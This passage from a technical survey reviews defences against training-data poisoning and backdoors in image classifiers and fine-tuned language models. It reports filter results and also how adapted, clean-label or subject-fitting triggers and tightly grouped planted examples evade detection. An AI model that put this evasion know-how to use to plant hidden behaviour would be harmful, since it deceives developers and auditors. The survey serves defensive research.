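The silhouette score measures the separation between two groups and is near 0 when they overlap and near 1 when they are far apart. The six earlier attacks scored 0.26 to 0.47, and the adapted ones scored 0.11 and 0.09.

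The share of planted images removed also doesn't reliably predict whether the backdoor survives. Spectral Signatures removed about 63% of the planted images in each of two earlier attacks. After retraining, the trigger worked on 1% of test images for one attack and 96% for the other.

The filters detected the adapted attacks much more easily when the researchers planted 1,000 images instead of 150, because the network inevitably learned a strong signal for such a common pattern. The adapted blended trigger worked on 76.5% of test images, compared with 89% for the ordinary version. When the researchers used their knowledge of which images were planted to find the best dividing line, the planted images lay closer to the good ones than in earlier attacks but were still partly distinct. A better filter might find that difference, although it would not have that knowledge.

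*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) argues that detecting planted examples without assumptions is an ill-defined task, so every defence, including filters of this type, must assume something about the data or the attack. A trigger is a pattern that predicts a label, but so is a real feature such as a collar on a dog. To separate the two, the filter needs an assumption, for example that planted images form a small and distant group. An attacker who knows the assumption can try to design an attack that violates it.

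### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Spectral Signatures has done badly in several recent tests against new attacks. *Checkerboard* (2026) reports that the filter caught none of the planted images on CIFAR-10 while flagging 15% of the good ones, and none on the larger IN-100 image set while flagging 19%. On tables of data, *CatBack* (2025) found that the filter failed in more than 75% of cases, and that planted rows were hardest to find when they made up the smallest share of the data. The filter also did badly in an older test in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019), where it flagged 135 images from a set of 800 that included 100 planted ones. For most pairs of classes, it found none of the planted images, even though the researchers had told it which class to check.

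These three papers each introduce an attack, so their authors had reason to present cases where the filter failed. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026) proposes a defence, which makes it a useful check. It combines the spectral score with a method that divides each class into clusters. On CIFAR-10 with 10% poisoning, using an attack that was not designed to evade either method, the spectral score reached an AUROC of only 54.5, where 50 is chance, and the clustering detected none of the poisoned examples.

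One possible explanation is that there were too many planted images. If the 10% is a share of the whole training set and all the planted images have the same label, they make up about half of that class. When a share ε of a class is planted, the centre of the planted group is (1 − ε)D from the class average and the centre of the good group is εD from it. At one half these distances are equal, so the squared score does not separate the groups. The filter needs enough planted images to create a strong direction, but they must still be a minority of the class.

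Researchers still use the method as part of larger defences. *SCRUB-FL* (2026) applies the spectral score in federated learning, where many devices train a shared model without pooling their data. Its formula doesn't square the score, and it flags examples that score far above the average. A singular vector can point in either of two opposite directions, so software that follows this formula has to check for both unusually high and unusually low scores, or it may flag the wrong examples. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) still lists Spectral Signatures and Sever among the established defences against poisoning.

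## Poisoned images that resemble clean ones

Most of the planted images in the last section had a wrong label, so a reviewer could have found them by checking images one at a time. In clean-label poisoning, the attacker keeps the correct labels and changes the pixels of ordinary training images too little for people to notice. A network trained on these images then gives the answer the attacker chose for one particular image, called the target, and behaves normally on the rest.

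*Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a security system that classifies images of luggage. An attacker wants the system to pass one particular bag as safe. A person checks every training image and finds nothing wrong, the system does well in its tests, and the error appears only when that bag arrives. In the paper's experiments on CIFAR-10, poisoning 1% of the training images lowered accuracy on other images by only about 0.1 percentage points.

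People are poor at spotting these images. *META-SIFT* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022) tested 48 professional annotators, giving each 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, a tenth of them poisoned. The annotators caught about 92% of images with deliberately wrong labels. When the attack changed only the pixels, they missed over 86% of the poisoned images, compared with the 90% they would have missed by flagging a tenth of the images at random. The images were only 32 pixels wide, so the result may not hold for larger ones.

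### The Witches' Brew filtering test

In 2020, Geiping and colleagues ran an outlier filter on CIFAR-10 with 4% of the training images poisoned, and averaged the results over six runs:

| Share filtered | Poisoned images removed | Good images removed | Poisoned, random removal | Good, random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 248 | 252 | 200 | 300 |
| 20% | 467 | 533 | 400 | 600 |

The totals of 500 and 1,000 are consistent with a filter applied only to the poisoned class, which has 5,000 images. The 2,000 poisoned images make up 4% of the whole set and 40% of that class. After the filter removed 10% of the class, 1,752 of the remaining 4,500 images were poisoned, so the poisoned share fell only from 40% to 39%.

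The filter barely beat chance because the poisoned images did not look unusual. Each was a real member of its class, altered very little. When Geiping and colleagues plotted how far the images' features lay from the class centre, the poisoned images were spread out like the clean ones. Poisoned images harm the model by pulling it in a shared direction, which a distance score does not measure. Masking probably also helped to hide them, since 40% of the class was poisoned.

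Removing a few poisoned images also does little to stop the attack. In a test on ImageNet, a much larger image collection, Geiping and colleagues randomly deleted half the training data, including poisoned images, and the attack still worked in all five runs.

### Deep k-NN and the neighbours' labels

Earlier clean-label attacks had left a clue in the network's features. Their poisoned images had the features of the target's class but the label of another class. For example, a poisoned picture of a frog might lie among aeroplanes. Peri, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Deep k-NN Defense Against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks*, built a filter on this mismatch:

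1. Compute each image's features in the network's next-to-last layer.
2. Find its k nearest neighbours among the training images.
3. Remove the image if its label is not the most common one among those neighbours.

The choice of k matters because poisoned images can be each other's nearest neighbours. If five poisoned frog images surround an aeroplane image and k is 3, a poisoned frog's three nearest neighbours may all be poisoned frogs, and the filter keeps it. If k is more than twice the number of poisoned images, they cannot form a majority. A defender does not know that number, so Peri and colleagues recommend a k between one and two times the size of a class. If k is much larger than that, the neighbours include images from other classes and the filter starts to remove good images.

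They compared it with simpler filters on two early attacks:

| Filter | Poisoned images removed, first attack | Good images removed | Poisoned images removed, second attack | Good images removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep k-NN | 799 of 800 | 0.6% | 510 of 510 | 4.3% |
| Distance to class centre | 395 of 800 | 1.0% | 509 of 510 | 9.1% |
| One-class SVM, ν = 0.01 | 168 of 800 | 1.0% | 114 of 510 | 7.1% |

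The one-class SVM did badly even though these poisoned images lay in the wrong part of the feature space. With ν = 0.01, it could flag only about 1% of each class in the first test. The test also gave all three filters an advantage, because the network that computed the features had trained only on clean data.

Deep k-NN relies on poisoned images lying among images of another class, but the attack from *Witches' Brew* does not put them there. *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman, 2022) later tested two filters against this attack. Deep k-NN lowered the attack's success rate only from 25% to 21%, while Spectral Signatures lowered it to 17%.

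### EPIC and isolated gradients

Yang and colleagues instead looked for signs of poisoning in the gradients. They first searched for the smallest group of poisoned images that could make an attack succeed on its own. This group contained only about 8% of the 500 poisoned images when the defender trained a network from scratch, but about 90% when the defender reused a pretrained network and trained only its last layer, a form of transfer learning.

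During training, the gradients of these effective images move away from those of their own class. Each moves along its own path, so the images end up isolated. Their loss need not be high, and filters that dropped the examples with the highest loss or lowest confidence removed more good images and missed effective ones. EPIC, the method that Yang and colleagues propose, drops isolated examples as training goes on:

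1. Train on all the data for a warm-up of 10 to 30 epochs when starting from scratch.
2. Compute a short version of each example's gradient, taken at the input to the last layer.
3. In each class, choose a set of medoids, which are examples placed so that every other example lies close to one of them. The medoids make up 10% to 30% of the data.
4. Assign each example to its nearest medoid, and drop any medoid that has no example but itself.
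5. Continue training, and repeat steps 2 to 4 every few epochs.

When a network was trained from scratch for 200 epochs, EPIC with 10% medoids cut the success rate of the *Witches' Brew* attack from 45% to 2.3%, and accuracy fell from 95.0% to 92.5%. With 30% medoids, the success rate was 0.7% and accuracy was 87.1%. With a pretrained network, EPIC cut another attack's success rate from 86% to 1% without lowering accuracy.

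EPIC looks for isolated points, so it has the same weakness as the nearest-neighbour detectors. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that effective poisoned images with clustered gradients could pass the filter. They expect such images to be difficult to make, but did not test any.

Branch, Pooladzandi and colleagues (2025), in *PUREVQ-GAN*, got much worse results with EPIC. Three attacks still succeeded 10%, 27% and 42% of the time, against 44% to 46% with no defence, and accuracy was 82% to 85%. They were proposing a rival method, which keeps every image but uses a network to rebuild it from 512 learned patterns, removing the fine changes. With this method, the three attacks succeeded at most 1.6% of the time, and accuracy was 91% to 95%. JPEG compression did nearly as well, with success rates of at most 1.8%. None of the attacks tested was designed to survive such processing.

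### What trusted examples add

It may be impossible to tell from the data alone whether a small group of unusual images shows a rare breed of dog or was planted by an attacker. Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2016), in *Learning from Untrusted Data*, describe an extreme case in which half of a dataset is real and the other half is a copy of it, shifted by a large amount. No algorithm can tell which half is real, however much data it has, but a verified example from the real half would identify it. More generally, a method may be able to narrow the possible answers to a short list, and the number of verified examples needed to choose among them grows only with the logarithm of the list's length.

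Labelled outliers help in practice too. In *ADBench*, most detectors given labels for just 1% of the anomalies beat the best detector given none. *ADBench* also warns that such labels may not cover every type of anomaly.

Many defences against poisoning assume a trusted set of 100 to 1,000 clean images, but Zeng and colleagues found that they can fail if that set contains poisoned images. One detector caught 99.95% of poisoned images when it learned from 100 clean ones, but only 3.11% when one of the 100 was poisoned.

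Outlier scores are also unreliable for picking a clean set. Zeng and colleagues used five scores to select the 100 most normal-looking images in each class, and several of the scores did worse than random selection. When one attack poisoned a tenth of a class, all 100 images selected by distance from a reconstructed class centre were poisoned.

Zeng and colleagues' own method, Meta-Sift, assumes that a model trained on clean images should do badly on poisoned ones. It looks for a split of the data in which a model trained on one part has the highest possible loss on the other. It gives each image a weight for how likely it is to belong in the training part, averages the weights over several runs, and keeps the top-ranked images. Zeng and colleagues report that these images were all clean under a wide range of attacks. Meta-Sift finds a small set of clean images and does not try to identify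 every poisoned one.

### SAGE's search from 22 verified images

Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, argue that an inspection careful enough to confirm that some images are clean will also confirm that others are poisoned, and that a filter should use both. Clean examples show only what is normal, which makes any departure from them suspect, so poisoned examples are needed to show which departures are dangerous. For CIFAR-10, they verify 22 images from the suspect training set, with two clean ones from each of the ten classes and two poisoned ones in total.

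Twenty-two images are far too few to train a classifier, so SAGE fits nothing to them. It first trains a network on a separate collection, CIFAR-100, to place images with the same label close together. The network is then frozen, and SAGE compares each suspect image with the verified ones:

1. Compute the cosine similarity sⱼ between the image's features and those of each verified image j. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way.
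2. Take a weighted vote, score = Σ exp(τsⱼ)gⱼ / Σ exp(τsⱼ), where gⱼ is 1 for a verified poisoned image and 0 for a clean one. The larger τ is, the more the closest images dominate.
3. Remove the image if the score is 0.5 or more.

An image equally similar to all 22 images scores 2/22, or 0.09, and stays. With τ = 13, an image with a similarity of 0.9 to both poisoned images and 0.6 to all the clean ones would score 0.83, and SAGE would remove it. The paper's appendix gives τ as about 13 in one test and 3.5 in another, apparently with the same settings. At 3.5 the same image would score only 0.22 and stay, so the method depends heavily on τ.

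SAGE detects poisoned images by their resemblance to one another, so they don't have to be rare or isolated. Density-based detectors miss planted examples that form a tight group, but the grouping makes them easier for SAGE to find.

*Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2024) describes forensic methods that start from a misclassified input and work back to the training examples responsible. A defender who relies on these methods for verified poisoned images can clean the data only after an attack has succeeded.

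### Results on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet

Han and colleagues poisoned 500 CIFAR-10 images with each of three attacks, at three strengths, and averaged 20 runs for each combination. The defender reused a pretrained network for two of the attacks and trained one from scratch for the third, which came from *Witches' Brew*.

| Filter | Poisoned images found, pretrained | All images removed, pretrained | Poisoned images found, from scratch | All images removed, from scratch |
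|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAGE | 490–500 | 769–995 | 480–496 | 827–897 |
| EPIC | 374–481 | 9,190–9,290 | 57–60 | 19,405–20,174 |
| Deep k-NN | 34–219 | 221–406 | 19–56 | 205–242 |
| Meta-Sift | 30–105 | 1,000 | 24–59 | 1,000 |

SAGE's recall was at least 96%, and its precision was 49% to 65%. It wrongly removed 270 to 505 clean images per run, at most about 1% of the clean data. Removing 900 images at random would have caught about nine poisoned ones.

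The comparison is unfair to two of the other filters, Meta-Sift and EPIC. Han and colleagues used Meta-Sift to discard the 1,000 images it ranked lowest, although it is designed to get the top of the ranking right. When training from scratch, EPIC removed about 40% of the data but only 12% of the poisoned images, which is worse than removing images at random. According to Yang and colleagues, most poisoned images in that setting are harmless and lie in large clusters that EPIC keeps on purpose, so the share of them it removes is a poor test of the filter. Losing 40% of the data is still a real drawback.

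SAGE also cut the success rates of two attacks to 0%, and that of the third from between 75% and 100% to between 0% and 5%. The figures for the third attack are hard to trust, though. At the lowest strength, Deep k-NN removed only 205 of 50,000 images, including 19 of the 500 poisoned ones, yet the attack's success rate fell from 75% to 10% and accuracy fell by five points. Removing so few images cannot plausibly explain either drop. The filtered and unfiltered networks probably trained under different conditions, which may have weakened the attack regardless of the filter. A run that removed random images would have shown this, but the paper has none. The counts of poisoned images found are therefore better evidence than the success rates.

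Tiny ImageNet, with 100,000 images in 200 classes, was harder to filter. Han and colleagues tested one attack with 250 poisoned images. SAGE removed 187 images, 126 of them poisoned, so its recall fell to about 50%. The attack's success rate fell from 30% to 10%, a difference of four successes in 20 runs. EPIC removed about 40,000 images and left the success rate at 30%. Yang and colleagues had reported that EPIC cut the rate from 40% to 0% in a similar test on ten datasets.

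SAGE also weakened four clean-label backdoor attacks without stopping them. Their triggers worked on 90% to 94% of test images before filtering and on 13% to 46% after. Accuracy stayed above 92%.

The balance of verified clean images across classes mattered more than their number. SAGE removed roughly 200 good images when Han and colleagues chose two verified images per class, but 1,500 to 2,200 when they chose the images at random. A random draw of 20 images misses about one of the ten classes on average. Good images from that class then have no clean example to match, and poisoned images may be their closest match. If Tiny ImageNet also needs two clean images per class, it would require 400 verified images.

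### Untested conditions

Han and colleagues did not test an attacker who knows about SAGE. They point out that such an attacker could make the poisoned images less alike, though this would probably weaken the attack. They make no claim about an attacker who knows which images the defender has verified.

They also assumed that the verified set contains no mistakes. If one of the 20 "clean" images in the example above is really poisoned, and is as similar to the suspect image as the two known poisoned ones, the score falls from 0.83 to 0.59, and SAGE still removes the suspect image. With two such mistakes, the score falls to 0.46, and SAGE keeps the image. In CIFAR-10, a tenth of the images in the poisoned class are poisoned. If an inspector couldn't tell them from clean ones, at least one of the two verified images from that class would be poisoned 19% of the time, and both would be poisoned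 1% of the time.

Each test used only one attack, which also produced the two verified poisoned images. A second attack on another class might leave images that resemble neither of them, and *ADBench* warns about this gap. SAGE's network was also trained on everyday photographs much like those it later filtered. Han and colleagues expect that it may do worse on other kinds of images, such as medical scans, and that other types of data would need separate tests.

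## Fine-tuning data for language models

Fine-tuning trains a pretrained language model further on examples of the work it should do, usually instructions paired with good responses. A few thousand examples can be enough. Companies often collect them from the public by asking for contributions or keeping people's conversations with a chatbot. As with a spam filter's training data, some examples may come from people who want the model to produce bad outputs. Others are noisy by accident, because the people who wrote or rated them were careless or undecided.

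### Turning a text into numbers

An outlier filter for text can start from several kinds of numbers, and each makes different examples look unusual:

| Representation | What it captures | What stands out | What looks normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | Subject and style | Off-topic text | A wrong answer to an ordinary question |
| Perplexity | How surprising the words are | Garbled text, stray words | Fluent text, true or false |
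| Loss | How surprising the response is, given the instruction | Wrong or difficult responses | Errors the model has already learned |
| Gradient | How the example would change the model | An unusual pull on the model | A harmful example with an ordinary pull |

A pretrained network represents texts as vectors, called embeddings, that are close together when the texts are on similar subjects. A right and a wrong answer to a sum may differ by a single digit, so their embeddings are nearly identical.

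Perplexity is the exponential of the average of −ln p, where p is the probability that a language model gives to each token (roughly, a word). If the model gives each of four words a probability of 0.5, the perplexity is 2. Adding a stray word with a probability of 0.0001 raises it to 11, but adding the same word to a passage of 99 words with a probability of 0.5 each raises it only to 2.2. ONION, a widely used filter, therefore tests words one at a time by deleting each and checking how far the perplexity falls.

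*SCOUT* (Afane, Satyam et al., 2025) tested ONION on text classifiers with hidden triggers. When the trigger was a rare string of letters, ONION cut the trigger's success rate from 91–100% to 5–30%. When the trigger was a word that fit the subject, such as an ordinary medical term among descriptions of symptoms, the success rate was still 51–76%.

Their own filter measures a word's influence rather than how odd it looks. It removes each word in turn, records how much a small classifier's score for the suspected class drops, and averages the drop over all examples that contain the word. It then discards the examples of that class that contain the most influential words. This cut the success rate of the subject-related triggers to between 25% and 44%.

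Like a one-class SVM, the rule flags a fixed share of words even in a clean dataset. In medical data, the most influential words include genuine symptoms. The rule also needs a suspected class, so it suits classifiers better than chatbots.

### Noisy preference labels

To make a chatbot's responses more useful, developers often show people two responses and ask which is better. A reward model learns to give the preferred response a higher score, and the developers train the chatbot to produce responses that score well. People's wrong or arbitrary choices therefore affect the chatbot's behaviour.

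Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, estimated how often people rate inconsistently by finding those who had rated nearly the same text twice. They counted two ratings as inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. Ratings were inconsistent in 20% of 683 pairs from PRISM, where people score chatbot responses, and 36% of 673 pairs from PluriHarms, where they score how harmful a request is. One person gave the same exchange, a "Hello" and a greeting in return, scores of 10, 50 and 100.

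The 36% figure from PluriHarms probably overestimates the noise. It is based on only seven pairs of prompts, and four of those pairs differed in meaning, so different scores could be correct. For the three pairs with the same meaning, 29% of the ratings differed by more than 15 points.

Removing the least consistent raters to reduce noise also shifts the overall judgments in the data. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half gave harm ratings 13 points higher on average, and filtering out the inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that the inconsistency is biased towards leniency and will not average out like random error. Part of the gap may come from the scale, since a person who rates almost everything at 100 can hardly be inconsistent. It is still unknown whether a reward model trained on the filtered ratings would be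 better.

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, estimated noise with Cleanlab, software based on Confident Learning, which compares each label with the prediction of a model that has not trained on it:

| Dataset | Who gave the labels | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and a language model | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | People | 3.6% |
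| UltraFeedback | A language model | 6.1% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 39.0% |
| SHP | People | 47.8% |

As with the Russian corpora, if a filter flags a large share of examples, the cause may be a weak model or a hard task more than bad labels. HH-RLHF consists of comparisons between two responses, but Pan and colleagues list 321,600 samples, about twice the number of comparisons, so they probably scored each response separately as good or bad. The better of two poor responses would then be labeled "good", while an accurate model would predict "bad".

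### R³M and sparse wrong labels

R³M, from Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, gives each comparison a number that can absorb a wrong label. An ordinary reward model sets the probability that people prefer one response to another at σ(m), where m is the difference between their scores and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). R³M changes this to σ(m + δᵢ) and minimizes, for each comparison i,

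−ln σ(m + δᵢ) + λ|δᵢ|.

A large δᵢ makes the label plausible even when the model gives the preferred response a much lower score. The penalty λ keeps most of the δᵢ at exactly zero, so the nonzero ones mark suspected errors. For a fixed reward model, the best value is

δᵢ = max(ln(1/λ − 1) − m, 0),

which takes almost no time to compute. R³M alternates this update with ordinary training steps.

The effect on training is a form of clipping. The slope of the ordinary loss, which is how strongly a comparison pulls on the reward model, is 1 − σ(m). Wherever δᵢ is above zero, substituting the formula gives a slope of exactly λ, so λ is a cap on the pull:

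| Score difference m | Ordinary pull | Pull with λ = 0.7 | Pull with λ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (model agrees with the label) | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 0 (model undecided) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| −1 (model mildly disagrees) | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| −4 (model strongly disagrees) | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.30 |

A wrong label always keeps at least a fraction λ of its influence. Setting λ low enough to make wrong labels nearly harmless also weakens correct labels on close comparisons, which the model still has the most to learn from.

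Bukharin and colleagues prove a bound on the squared error of the learned scores. Up to a constant, the bound is 4s/n + C₀K/n, where n is the number of comparisons, s is the number of wrong labels, K is the number of possible prompt-response combinations, and C₀ is another constant. Clean data would give an error of order K/n. The effect of the wrong labels therefore disappears as n grows if their share of the data shrinks toward zero, the same condition that limited the gradient filter of van Erven and colleagues. A dataset in which a fifth of ratings are inconsistent is far from meeting this condition.

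The theorem's bound also holds for an ordinary reward model, so it does not show that R³M finds the incorrect labels. The proof sets λ to 1/n in an objective that averages the log-probabilities but not the penalty, which corresponds to λ = 1 in the formula for δᵢ. At that value, ln(1/λ − 1) is minus infinity, every δᵢ stays at zero, and R³M is identical to ordinary training.

In simulated robot tasks, Bukharin and colleagues tested R³M, their method for handling outlier labels, by reversing the labels of the clearest comparisons. They measured performance as a share of what training on the true reward would have achieved. On two of the three tasks, R³M and ordinary training both scored between 0.88 and 0.94 with 6% of the labels reversed. With 25% reversed, R³M scored 0.21 and 0.26, compared with 0.09 and 0.21 for ordinary training, so it helped, but both methods largely failed.

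They also applied R³M to direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. Another language model judged how often the responses beat those of the model before preference training, on 800 prompts per task:

| Method | Win rate, dialogue | Win rate, summaries |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on all comparisons | 59.9% | 57.7% |
| DPO after deleting suspect comparisons | 55.1% | 62.6% |
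| DPO with R³M | 64.1% | 62.1% |

Deletion here meant training once, dropping every comparison whose score difference was below a threshold, and training again, which doubled the compute. It improved results on the summaries but worsened them on the dialogues, while R³M improved both. With 800 prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so R³M and deletion are tied on summaries, and the gains of about four points over DPO are only suggestive.

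R³M flagged 10.8% of the summary comparisons and 1.2% of the dialogues from HH-RLHF, the dataset in which Cleanlab flagged 39%. Both HH-RLHF figures depend on the method and its settings, so neither is a reliable count of wrong labels.

### Leaving suspect labels unmatched

R³M judges a comparison only by the scores of its own two responses. SelectiveRM, which Pan and colleagues published in May 2026, also looks at similar responses. It uses optimal transport, a method for finding the cheapest way to match one collection to another. Here, one collection contains the labels and the other contains the reward model's predictions:

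1. Compute a fixed embedding zᵢ for each response, and let rᵢ be its label.
2. Set the cost of matching label i to the prediction r̂ⱼ for response j at ‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖² + ℓ(rᵢ, r̂ⱼ), where ℓ is the loss. A match is cheap if the responses are similar and the prediction fits the label.
3. Find the cheapest matching that covers only a share κ of the data.
4. Update the reward model on the matched labels alone, then repeat.

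Suppose a harmless response is labelled "harmful", and the model gives both it and its neighbours a 10% probability of harm. Any nearby match has a cost of at least −ln 0.1, or 2.3. Predictions that fit the label better belong to distant responses, and the distance raises the cost of those matches too. Correctly labelled responses might have a cost of 0.1 each. With κ = 0.8, the solver leaves the fifth of the data with the highest costs unmatched, which probably includes the mislabelled response.

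Like ν in the one-class SVM, κ fixes in advance how much data is discarded. Pan and colleagues set κ to 1 minus the Cleanlab estimate. This would discard 39% of HH-RLHF, and most of the discarded data is probably good if R³M's figure is more accurate.

Researchers tested SelectiveRM on the three datasets with the fewest flagged labels, after reversing 20% of the labels. Its mean squared error was slightly lower than that of 15 existing methods on all three. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the error was 0.057, compared with 0.062 for the best existing method and 0.089 for ordinary training. A version without the embedding distance also reached 0.062. Across the three datasets, that version achieved 84% to 90% of the full method's improvement over ordinary training, so most of the improvement came from leaving out poorly matched labels rather than from comparing texts.

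SelectiveRM was tested against 15 rivals, but R³M was not among them, so the evidence doesn't show which of the two is better. In principle, SelectiveRM can remove a wrong label's influence completely, while R³M can only cap it. But SelectiveRM may also lose correct labels to which the reward model gives a low probability, which R³M keeps. Both methods need the reward model's predictions to differ from the wrong labels, so neither can detect concentrated noise. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that deliberate noise could imitate the consistency their method relies on. The matching may also take too much computation for very large datasets.

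### GradSentry and the shape of one gradient

Spectral Signatures and Sever look for a direction that many planted examples share, so their scores depend on the rest of the dataset. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GradSentry*, score each example on its own. They use the gradient of the language model's last layer, which turns the model's internal state into word probabilities. This gradient is a matrix, and its singular values measure its strength along each of its main directions. Before fine-tuning begins, GradSentry filters the data as follows:

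1. Compute the gradient for one example, and keep an eighth of the rows and an eighth of the columns to save time.
2. Find the 16 largest singular values and divide each by their sum, which gives shares p₁ to p₁₆.
3. Compute the spectral entropy, −Σ pⱼ ln pⱼ, and divide it by ln 16 so that it lies between 0 and 1.
4. Plot the distribution of scores over the whole dataset, and put the threshold at the lowest point between the two main peaks. If there are no clear peaks, use 0.7.
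5. Remove every example above the threshold.

With four singular values instead of 16, shares of 0.85, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.05 give a score of 0.42, while shares of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 give 0.92. Clean examples tend to have one dominant direction, as in the first case. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a planted example's gradient spreads over more directions because the example has to teach both the normal task and the hidden behaviour.

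Each example's score does not depend on the other examples, so planted examples can't mask one another by forming a tight group. Only the threshold depends on the whole dataset.

The tests used Llama-2-7B, four question-answering datasets and four types of trigger, with 10% of the examples planted. GradSentry caught every planted example in all 16 combinations of dataset and trigger. Filtering reduced the triggers' success rate from between 50% and 99.5% to zero. Recall stayed at 100% when Zhao and colleagues varied the planted share from 1% to 90%.

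The cost in good data varied more. On the WebQA dataset, the precision was only 54% to 58%, so the filter removed 250 to 300 good examples along with the 340 planted ones. The table also shows how much data the filters keep when nothing is planted, with two rivals for comparison. CUBE clusters the model's internal representations of the examples, and GraCeFul clusters their gradients:

| Dataset | GradSentry's F1, 10% planted | Clean data kept, GradSentry | Clean data kept, CUBE | Clean data kept, GraCeFul |
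|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebQA | 0.70–0.73 | 89.4% | 79.5% | 52.5% |
| FreebaseQA | 0.998–0.999 | 99.9% | 66.2% | 95.7% |
| CoQA | 0.996–0.997 | 99.9% | 56.8% | 77.6% |
| NQ | 0.97–0.98 | 99.4% | 91.2% | 91.7% |

GraCeFul did better than GradSentry on the poisoned version of WebQA, where it caught 89% of the planted examples and removed almost no good ones. On the clean version, GraCeFul discarded nearly half the data, probably because a clustering rule tends to split off a group even when nothing has been planted. If 1% of a dataset were planted and GradSentry wrongly flagged 9% of the good data, it would lose about nine good examples for each planted one.

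The most important limit of the GradSentry tests is that every planted response ended with the same phrase, an invitation to click on a link. The gradient of the last layer is a sum with one term per word, which is the error in predicting that word multiplied by the model's internal state at that point. An out-of-place phrase after a short answer adds several large terms, which would spread the gradient over more directions. GradSentry may therefore partly be detecting long and surprising endings, and it might miss a planted response that looked like a normal answer.

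Zhao and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew the method and tried to make the planted examples look ordinary to it. The filter caught all of them, but the phrase about the link was still there. They say the test was not exhaustive and leave stronger attacks, aimed directly at the entropy score, for later work. The choice of layer also matters, since for many of the earlier layers the automatic threshold flagged nearly every example.

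### A screening test from September 2026

Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, studied planted examples with no such giveaway. Their purpose was to make the fine-tuned model more likely to repeat questions that other people had contributed. The researchers mixed 100 of them with 5,040 ordinary mathematics examples, then tried three detectors designed for text:

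- CVDD learns a small set of vectors that describe normal text.
- DATE trains a network on exercises about words and their order, and uses its performance as a sign of what is normal.
- SIK turns embeddings into a sparser set of features and scores those.

Each detector screened the instructions alone, the responses alone, and the two together, and flagged 2% of the texts. A language model also judged each complete example on its relevance, helpfulness, safety and respect for privacy. The F1 scores were:

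| Method | Instructions | Responses | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVDD | 0 | 0.378 | 0.139 |
| DATE | 0.038 | 0 | 0 |
| SIK | 0 | 0.020 | 0 |
| Language-model judge | not tested | not tested | 0.024 |

Five of the ten configurations found no planted examples, although the paper's text describes this as "most". Flagging 2% of the data at random would give an F1 of about 0.02, so SIK on responses and the judge did no better than chance. Only 1.7% of the examples the judge flagged were planted, slightly less than the share in the whole dataset.

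The best configuration, CVDD on responses, caught 39% of the planted examples, and 63% of the examples it flagged were good data. It would leave about 60 planted examples in the training set. In several of Furukawa and Oprea's settings, 50 planted examples raised leakage about as much as larger numbers did, so even the best filter might not have reduced the leakage.

On instructions, DATE had a recall of 40% but a precision of only 2%. About two of the 100 or so instructions it flagged were planted, so only about five planted instructions can have been left after Furukawa and Oprea merged duplicate texts, which they did before scoring. The planted set must therefore have reused a handful of instructions many times. A simple count might have caught this repetition, but merging the duplicates removed it.

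### Why fluent examples on the right subject look normal

The planted examples in this test were ordinary mathematical text in a mathematical dataset. Their embeddings lay among those of the good examples, and their fluent wording would give them ordinary perplexity. A judge reading them one at a time would find reasonable requests and replies. They were harmful because of their combined effect on the model, which none of these scores measures.

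*A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "input stealthiness" for how well poisoned data avoid detection by an algorithm or a human reviewer. Clean-label text often avoids detection because a response has no single correct form for a reviewer to check it against.

GradSentry's success is consistent with the failures in the September test, because its planted responses contained something that did not belong. Furukawa and Oprea did not test a gradient-based filter. Such a filter might do better than one based on embeddings, because a gradient describes an example's effect on the model more directly, but the good examples in a specialised dataset also shift the model towards mathematics.

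An embedding-based detector can miss a tight group of planted examples because the group makes its own region look dense, as happened in the spam experiments. Planted examples scattered among the good ones can escape detection without forming a dense group. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) report in *Phantom Transfer* that embedding-based outlier filters left a planted preference in place.

### Checks alongside the filter

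Draganov and colleagues recommend combining records of where the data came from, checks on the whole dataset, and audits of the trained model. If one example turns out to be planted, a team with records of who sent it can inspect or remove everything from the same source, including examples that look normal. This works less well if the sender used many accounts.

Checks on the whole dataset can find patterns that no single example shows, such as the reused instructions in the September test. Furukawa and Oprea call for screening that considers how contributions affect the privacy of other people's data, as well as whether each one looks acceptable. They also tested computing the training loss only on the responses, not the instructions. This reduced the number of instructions the model repeated almost word for word, but planted examples still increased the leakage in most settings.

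Auditors question the finished model to look for unexpected preferences or behaviour. They can find the effects of examples that passed every filter, but only after the developer has paid for the training. Draganov and colleagues found that audits sometimes detected tampering, but did worse when the planted behaviour appeared only in response to a trigger. GradSentry, by contrast, needs the training data, so someone who has only the model can't use it.

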